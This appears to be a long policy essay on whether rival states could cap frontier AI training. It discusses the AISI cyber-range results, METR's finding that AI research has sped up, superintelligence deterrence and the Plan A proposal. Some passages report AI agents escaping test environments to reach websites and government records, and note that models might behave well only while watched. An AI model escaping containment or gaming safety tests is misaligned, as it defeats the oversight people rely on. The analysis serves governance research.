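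The incidents gave the United States and China something concrete to discuss. After their leaders' summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger a notification. The Australian case showed that such accidents can cross borders, since an American company's agent got into another government's records.

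But Trump made his "hoax" remarks two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack had evidently not persuaded him that AI might take over. In November his AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI. The administration has not announced mandatory reporting, IBTimes UK notes, and companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late. Triolo thinks both governments would have to require reports from their own companies before an international channel could work, since Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard of.

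American officials have mostly treated the problem as one of cybersecurity. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise blames the laboratories' security practices and government oversight of AI. On this view the remedy is better containment and supervision, which a government can require at home without limiting the size of training runs.

The reaction in Beijing was also mixed. The Beijing Review article said the weakness in AI governance "can no longer be ignored". In September the government published a new version of its AI safety framework, which raises the question of whether AI that speeds up its own progress could escape human control. Yet Thorbecke writes that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered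 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter these risks and said its developers might need to speed up to feel them.

Xu's remark suggests that accidents may not lead to a cap on training, because the same event could persuade one side that AI is dangerous and the other that American companies are careless or simply ahead. The incidents seem to have made both governments more willing to discuss runaway agents, but neither has concluded that it should limit its own training.

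### A halt until developers can show control

If the danger is that nobody can control a model, a cap is needed only until somebody can. That suggests a conditional halt, in which developers stop at an agreed limit until they can show that larger models would stay under control. Governments would give up less than under a permanent cap, because they would only postpone the benefits of larger models.

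A condition for ending the pause also makes it easier for optimistic and pessimistic governments to sign the same agreement. A government that thinks control is a matter of careful engineering expects a short pause, while one that thinks control is almost impossible expects a long one. If Hubinger's assessment is right and no laboratory knows how to control superintelligence, the pause could last many years. The optimistic government would then have agreed to something close to a permanent cap, and might want to leave.

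The nearest official proposal came in September 2026, when Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail tests of safety and control, according to Hindustan Times. Their rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and was not selling them. Governments would need rules for what companies do with models inside their laboratories to prevent that kind of accident, and they might have to stop the training run to prevent a much more capable system from escaping.

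The parties would also have to agree on what counts as proof. They could, for example, leave an agent a way out of its test environment and see whether the agent takes it. But a model that recognises the test might behave well only while someone is watching, and a method that works on today's models might fail on one trained with ten times the compute. A sensible agreement would raise the limit in steps and require new evidence at each one.

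Collecting that evidence would raise the problem of secrecy again, since a government would want to test its rival's most advanced models before agreeing to lift the halt. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Testing the systems that monitor and restrain a model does not seem to carry the same risks as testing the model itself, so rivals could examine each other's control methods together. A shared research cluster could give safety researchers enough computing power to work on large models during the halt and let both states try out ways of verifying how the other uses its chips. The cluster would carry the risks of shared infrastructure, but both states would know where its machines were.

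Neither state would want the other to be released from the halt first. If each could resume training as soon as its own models passed, the two would race to pass the test, and the trailing state would have a reason to keep finding fault with the leader's evidence while it caught up. The parties could instead lift the limit for both at once and require whichever state had found a reliable method to share it with the other. The shared interest in a rival's safety would matter most here, because sharing the method would help the rival build larger models as well as safer ones.

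If negotiators set the limit near today's largest runs, companies could keep using the agents that caused the 2026 incidents, and governments would need either ordinary security rules to contain them or a rollback. Like any fixed limit, a halt would also weaken as algorithms improved. Rendall and colleagues expect that people could eventually develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a halt would give researchers only limited time to work on control.

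## Offensive cyber and automated AI research: dangers that also bring power

Two rivals could agree fairly easily not to build an AI system that nobody can direct, since it would make a poor weapon. It would be much harder for them to give up models that break into computer networks on command or speed up the development of better AI, because a government may want those abilities even if it fears what the models might do.

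### Why cheating pays

A state that secretly breaks a cap keeps all the power the forbidden model brings but bears only part of the harm. In the earlier game's row for automated AI research, the cheater expects 27 points of strategic gain and 2 of civil benefit, against 10 points of expected catastrophe, for a net gain of 19. Its rival, which built nothing, faces the same 10 points of expected catastrophe and falls 27 points behind, for a net loss of 37. Their combined result is −18, compared with −2 when both obey the cap.

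A state gains this much from cheating only because its rival keeps the agreement. If both states build, each gets −17. Each government's restraint therefore gives the other a chance to gain by cheating, and both governments can work this out.

The temptation to cheat may be stronger in reality than in the game. A rival that obeys the cap does not advance, so an undetected cheater's lead grows every month. The rewards also come sooner than the harm. An intelligence service could use a better hacking model as soon as it was ready, while the catastrophe might never happen.

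### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack computer networks. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

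Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the fictional company's research systems. AISI gave the models this goal and no further instructions. They formed and tested theories about the defences and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

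The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some of Windows' security features. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than it observed.

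Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test is therefore good evidence that models can attack ordinary networks unaided, but weak evidence about networks with alert staff.

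### Why spies want it and defenders need it

Intelligence agencies break into foreign networks to read messages, copy weapon designs and prepare to sabotage an enemy's equipment. They can do this in peacetime, often without anyone proving who did it. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site without an air raid. Governments use hacking every day, whereas the weapons they have given up are mostly ones they seldom expected to use.

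Skilled hackers are scarce, so an agency has to choose its targets. A model that can do the same work for a few hundred dollars would let it attack many more. This would greatly benefit a state that has the model before its rivals do.

The harm from a cyberweapon can spread well beyond the intended target. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, kept it secret and built a tool to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

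The story also shows why governments cannot easily separate attack from defence. The agency had the same knowledge whether it used the flaw or reported it to Microsoft. Defenders must find weaknesses before they can repair them, which is why companies hire testers to break into their own networks. An AI model that finds a flaw likewise helps whoever is running it, whether they want to exploit the flaw or repair it.

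A ban on models with this skill would therefore also deny them to defenders, and it may come too late to keep them from attackers. AISI found that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. He wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and many will need AI to do that.

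The earlier game left out offensive cyber, but its formulas still apply. Suppose each state loses 20 in a cyber catastrophe, as it did in a terrorist attack, each programme carries a 10% risk of causing one, and the strategic gain is 20. Monitoring again reduces the payoff by 1. The result depends on the benefit of building, which here includes the value of finding one's own weaknesses.

| Benefit of building | Both hold | Build alone | Hold alone | Both build |
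|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 18 | −20 | −1.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 20 | −20 | 0.2 |

With a benefit of 2, the two states narrowly prefer a cap, but each is strongly tempted to break it, and at 4 they prefer no cap. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in the case for a cyber cap. If the same models help defence enough, governments will not want a cap even if they could trust each other completely.

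Governments can also secure their own networks, require developers to vet customers who want hacking tools, and agree not to attack hospitals or power stations. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a global agreement on AI and has promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, so he would not need to convince them of the danger.

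### How AI speeds up AI research

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out until 2027. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* ("Two OpenAI models pass a demanding computer-security test") reports that he told Sky News defenders' work was becoming harder because AI now helps improve AI models.

In this feedback loop, developers hand some of their coding and experiments to a model, which helps them finish the next model sooner. The new model can do more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

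AI already does parts of this work well. In one test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

Speeding up some steps speeds up the whole process by less. If AI made half of a project's work instantaneous, the project would still take half as long as before. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review is now the constraint. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found.

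*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

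Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. In her simple formula, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a twofold to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that the multiple is now about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so they add little support to her guess.

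### What the newest measurements show

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its main measure combined benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

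METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

There are good reasons for caution. Benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. But the result surprised people who study the subject. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

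Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads", which was 26% in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The index does not measure the speed of research, so a rising share would not by itself prove that progress had accelerated. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

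Anthropic changed its assessment within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

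On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. On November 9, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The earlier finding of no sustained doubling therefore no longer describes where Anthropic thinks it is heading, but the company has not claimed that its released models do research on their own.

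Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely by the time it reached this point. Those precautions are sensible for a valuable technology as well as a dangerous one.

### How a small lead might grow

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and both follow the same path. If the pace of progress doubles, the leader makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. The gap in ability therefore widens even if the other country stays six months behind.

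If the country behind cannot speed up at all, it does worse. After a year in which the leader moves twice as fast as before, a six-month lead grows to eighteen months of progress at the old rate.

Compute can make the gap harder to close. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) notes that chips are used to train the best models, run them for users, and carry out the experiments that lead to better methods. A country with more chips can therefore train a stronger AI researcher, run more copies of it, and test more of its ideas. CNAS expects this advantage to reinforce itself, though it wrote the report to support American leadership in AI.

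Rivals can also catch up by training on a leading model's answers, reading published research, hiring its developers or stealing its weights. The shrinking gap between open and closed models on hacking tests suggests ideas still spread quickly. Secrecy could slow that spread. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

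### The growth a state would give up

Under a cap, a state would lose economic gains as well as military power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists economic growth and productive capacity first among the ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

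If better AI added one percentage point a year to growth, an economy would be about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is about $3 trillion a year. Nobody knows whether the actual effect on growth would be larger or smaller.

AI companies already have a lot to lose from a cap. In May 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading developers' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Some of this money would otherwise have gone to other businesses, so company revenue is not the same as national growth. But it pays for more chips and gives companies and their investors a strong reason to lobby against a cap.

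In the game, the civil benefit of automated research was 2, but the expected loss from catastrophe is so large that this benefit would have to exceed 18 before both states preferred a race to a cap. So economic growth alone need not lead states to reject a cap. Businesses could also keep using existing models during a freeze, and many have yet to make full use of them. CNAS warns that states may fail to turn AGI into wealth or power at a reasonable cost.

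### When fear of losing favours a limit

If automated AI research could put one country permanently ahead, each government would be tempted to seek that lead but should also worry about being left behind. A limit on both countries would protect each from that outcome. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, make the related argument that an AI arms race can itself motivate rivals to accept common rules.

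In the earlier game, the strategic gains cancel when both states build, so it understates this fear. Suppose instead that, if neither programme causes a catastrophe, each state has an equal chance of winning the race. The winner gains 30, but the loser loses 60 because it may lose its independence. Each state then expects about −29 from a race instead of −17, while the cap is still worth −1, so the fear of losing makes a cap more attractive to both.

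It also makes cheating easier to deter. A state that breaks the cap alone still expects 19, but it gets −29 if its rival finds out in time and starts building. It should comply if the chance of detection is above about 42%, compared with 56% in the original game.

But the same fear makes a broken cap more dangerous. A state that complies while its rival cheats now expects −64 instead of −37, so a government that doubts its rival's honesty has more reason to start building first. Fear of a runaway lead therefore supports a cap only if inspectors can catch a breach in time.

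The argument also holds only if both governments think they might lose, because a government sure of winning has no use for the insurance. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. James Fearon thinks that even a country with a large AI lead could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. A government that agrees with him has less to fear from losing and less to gain from winning.

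Developers have behaved much as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI but not from President Trump or Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and critics called the company's position contradictory. A company that wants everyone to stop but won't stop alone has the preferences of a player in that game, though its call for a slowdown may also simply be good publicity.

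Governments hedge in a similar way, or their advisers want them to. CNAS recommends that Washington both set up channels with Beijing to discuss AI and prepare to steal or copy AGI if China gets it first.

Governments have less reason to fear a runaway lead in offensive cyber than in automated AI research. An attack often reveals the weakness it used, which defenders can then repair, and open models follow the best closed ones within months. A government may still worry about a devastating first strike, or about a small lead in hacking that could keep growing if automated research were producing it.

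### Can a cap single out either ability?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are general-purpose models. To solve Zero Energy, they used knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography, and the ability to plan experiments and learn from failures. Software engineers need the same knowledge and skills. Refusals and filters limit what users can do with a model, but they don't limit the compute used to train it.

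A training cap meant to prevent this level of hacking would have to stop GPT-6 Astra while permitting GPT-5.6 Sol. That might be impossible if the difference in hacking ability came mostly from better training methods rather than a larger run. Since both models already exist, governments would also have to decide what to do with their weights. A cap could still prevent more capable successors, but it would also block all their other uses.

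Automated AI research is just as hard to separate from general ability, since it requires coding, scientific reasoning and sound judgement. OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to advance alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Banning such a system could therefore slow alignment research along with other AI research.

Freezing the size of training runs might not slow AI progress to its old pace. Suppose that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each. On Cotra's assumptions, if the total doubled to four units, algorithms would contribute three. A treaty that stopped all growth in training compute would leave those three units, 1.5 times the old total. The treaty would probably slow progress more than this, because bigger models would no longer arrive to help with the research. But companies could also move chips from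 the forbidden runs to experiments, each far below the cap.

Governments that wanted to stop the feedback loop would therefore have to limit research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose. They would need to know how quickly a rival's AI was improving and how much of the research AI was doing. METR needed 11 weeks, about 15 interviews and extensive confidential data to make an uncertain estimate for one company that cooperated. A rival government's inspectors would want at least as much access, and they would learn the methods that Anthropic removed from the public version.

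Benchmark scores are less revealing because they show how fast models are improving but not why, so METR could publish its 1.9 figure. But a cheater could distort the scores by withholding its best models. For example, Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

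## Superintelligence

Many researchers expect automated AI research to lead to superintelligence. In the earlier game, superintelligence had both the largest shared loss and the largest prize for whoever builds it alone. People who accept both points still disagree about whether superintelligence is a good target for a cap.

Supporters note that no state has superintelligence, so none would have to give it up. If it escaped control, it could destroy the country that built it along with everyone else, which gives even bitter rivals a reason to stop. Hospitals, banks and software companies could keep using the AI they already have. Sceptics answer that it might give one state lasting dominance over all the others, that governments would have to act on a danger nobody has yet seen, and that nobody knows how large a training run would produce superintelligence.

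### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race for AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman respond to supporters of such a race by starting from their assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states are well informed and put survival first, and work out what else would follow.

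To give a state a decisive advantage, an AI system would need a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress or interfere before it went too far. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. An American project capable of building such a system would threaten China and Russia's main protection. Either country might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyber attacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

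Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might hide the project, though its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either. It would stop Chinese spies from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

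If a US project to build superintelligence succeeded, its builders would have a system able to defeat any superpower's armed forces, including their own. A sudden jump in the system's abilities would leave them little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Even if they kept control, the few people in command would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, so a race meant to defend American democracy could end up destroying it.

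On this reasoning, both states would rather hold back as long as the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival is holding back too, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

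### Checking the assumptions

The assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage creates much of the danger of racing to build it, as well as the temptation. If AI improves gradually, rivals have less reason to attack and engineers have more time to work on control. A government might then race for smaller gains, such as faster economic growth or better cyber weapons, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives it little reason to stop. Katzke and Futerman think a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but the two are hard to separate when the same companies are pursuing both.

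States may also want more than survival. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim would value dominance in itself, so it would have more to gain from racing while its rivals held back.

Even a government that cares only about survival may decide to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States puts its own risk of losing control at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change its decision only by cutting the chance of a Chinese breakthrough below 10%. A government that trusted its engineers more and put its own risk at 1% would want that chance below 1%, and so would need stricter inspections.

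The argument about democracy will also persuade some people more than others. Legislators and voters have good reason to fear a superintelligence that a few officials control, but a leader who expects to be one of those officials may not.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development and that no economy would depend on it before it existed. States could keep the project's chips separate from military chips, so that inspectors learned few military secrets. But Hendrycks and colleagues observe that several of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing projects meant to lead to superintelligence. These companies also sell AI to the public, so inspectors may be able to tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one only by its size. Judging by size works if the dangerous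 scale is well above the commercial one. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make control harder.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop each other without a treaty. A state that builds a highly capable AI could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first. They could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. That claim is hard to test, because states keep sabotage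 secret and a successful threat leaves no sabotage to observe.

The threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose successful sabotage wipes out a lone builder's gains and destroys equipment worth 10. In the earlier game, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, building superintelligence alone stops being worthwhile only when the chance of successful sabotage exceeds about 84%.

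The threat of sabotage could prepare the way for a cap. A state that expects its rival to wreck any bid for dominance gives up little by promising not to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. A country that did open its data centres would already be providing some of the access that treaty inspectors need. A treaty could then add an agreed limit, so that neither government had to guess which training run would provoke an attack.

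The same threat could also lead to war. A government whose data centre had burned down might retaliate, and a rival that feared losing its last chance to act might strike early on weak evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly attacked the leader, though players in a game risk less than real leaders. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says a state could prevent attacks on its AI projects by hardening or hiding them, threatening retaliation, or reassuring and rewarding its rival. Under mutual assured malfunction, hardening and hiding would be provocative, since a state whose data centres were safe from sabotage could pursue its bid without interference. Mueller also notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyber attack or an act of sabotage, which weakens the threat to retaliate. Rivals may therefore find covert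 sabotage more tempting than open attack.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025 aims to prevent superintelligence without relying on threats alone. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human goals and that no government would accept even a 10% chance of extinction from another technology. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

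They put the United States and China in charge because they think these two could bring almost every other country into the halt. It has to be worldwide because, they estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The two would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined and threaten the rest with sanctions. They would be the first members of a small governing council, and each would use its own intelligence services to check compliance, because neither would trust the other's word.

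The halt could also attract governments that do not worry about runaway AI, because it would delay mass unemployment, reduce the risk of a war over AI and keep dangerous tools from criminals. But each reason for joining could also become a condition for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before they lifted the restrictions. A government that cared only about keeping AI under control might then have to wait for its partners to solve problems it considered domestic.

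The United States and China would also give up different things. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, along with forgone benefits, harm to industry and financial markets, and the secrets inspectors might expose. China, which is behind, would escape a race it might lose. But Beijing could still complain that the plan would let people keep using the best American models while barring everyone from training new ones at that scale.

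Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that much less time remains than their draft assumed, although people still direct the research. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for their plan does not exist, and they suggest starting with small steps such as transparency.

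### Keeping the AI we have

Supporters of a halt can tell voters that they would keep the AI they use today, which could be very valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 level, it would change the world over twenty years as much as the internet did.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the promise is weaker than it sounds. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A company could keep selling its current model but could not train a successor of the same size. The old model would gradually become out of date on laws, software and security flaws. The company could update it only with smaller runs, and the larger of these could use only methods that inspectors had approved. Anyone with chips equivalent to more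 than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Self-driving cars and other specialised systems would have exemptions.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they expect better algorithms to make models of the same size more capable. A limit just above today's largest training runs would keep the promise in full, since companies could replace every current model with a better one, but it would also leave more room for dangerous progress. A halt that disrupts ordinary users less therefore also protects them less. A government that fears extinction will probably accept the lower limit, while one with milder worries will mostly see the losses.

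### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has proposed a version that gives up less. Its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The proposal, called Plan A, is essentially an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* points out. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

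The fullest summary is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario. The plan works in stages.

- Both governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
- They trace the existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips.
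- Companies keep training and selling models, but below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.
- During the pause, they set huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on controlling more powerful ones, inside data centres built to hold them.

A cheater could use the missing 1.5% of chips, but the group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deadline exists partly for this reason, and also because treaties tend to collapse and better algorithms would eventually let small, hidden computers train dangerous models.

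Scher and colleagues want a halt that would set the limit below existing models and restrict research, whereas Plan A lets models improve and requires companies to publish their methods. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the Plan A scenario, output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so a citizens' dividend supports the rest. These figures come from the group's own model, and many governments might find them more frightening than attractive.

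The group thinks China might agree because it shares some of America's fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up more because it is ahead, and one of the plan's principles is that other companies and countries should catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo accepts that the leading power would be restraining itself, but argues that the United States has more to fear from its own AI than it ever had from its own nuclear weapons, since warheads don't turn on their owners and are of little use for seizing power at home.

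The most serious technical objection is that if the deal fails, a new race would begin with far more computing power than today's, because chips would keep accumulating for years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* shows that the size of this risk depends on what would have happened without a deal. Making a later race faster adds little risk if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, but could add a lot if that risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would have slowed progress anyway. The AI Futures Project proposes that the two countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. That would bring back the threat of sabotage, this time with both sides' consent, and each would have to believe that the other's data centres would really be destroyed.

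Friedman also objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that an American president cannot simply order all this, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate must approve formal treaties. The group itself puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the group should still recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

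### What leaders would have to believe

All these proposals assume that leaders take superintelligence seriously, but leaders who do may still disagree about what it would be like. The table applies the earlier game to five beliefs about it. As before, the civil benefit of building adds 2 to a state's payoff and monitoring subtracts 1. A decisive advantage adds 60, a small one adds 5, and a catastrophe subtracts 100, except in the last row, where it subtracts 20.

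| What a government believes | Both hold | Build alone | Hold alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | −1 | 46 | −64 | −17 |
| The same, but only a 10% chance that it is possible at all | −1 | 6.4 | −6.4 | 0.1 |
| Decisive, with a 1% risk of catastrophe | −1 | 60.4 | −60.4 | 0 |
| Small advantage, with a 10% risk of a huge catastrophe | −1 | −3.5 | −14.5 | −17 |
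| Small advantage, with a 10% risk of a limited catastrophe | −1 | 4.5 | −6.5 | −1.8 |

A government that doubts superintelligence is possible would prefer no cap, but on these numbers it would favour one if it put the chance above about 16%. A leader who thinks superintelligence is real but decades away will see little reason to accept a cap now. Such sceptics should object least to a high limit, which forbids only training runs they don't expect to matter, and most to a low one.

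A government confident that it can control a superintelligence is harder to persuade. If it puts the risk of losing control at 1%, it slightly prefers a race to a cap, even with perfect inspections. But fear of losing the race can favour a cap here too, as it did with automated research. If losing were worth −120 and winning 60, a race would be worth about −29 to each state. A government confident of control might therefore still accept a cap if it doubted that it would win.

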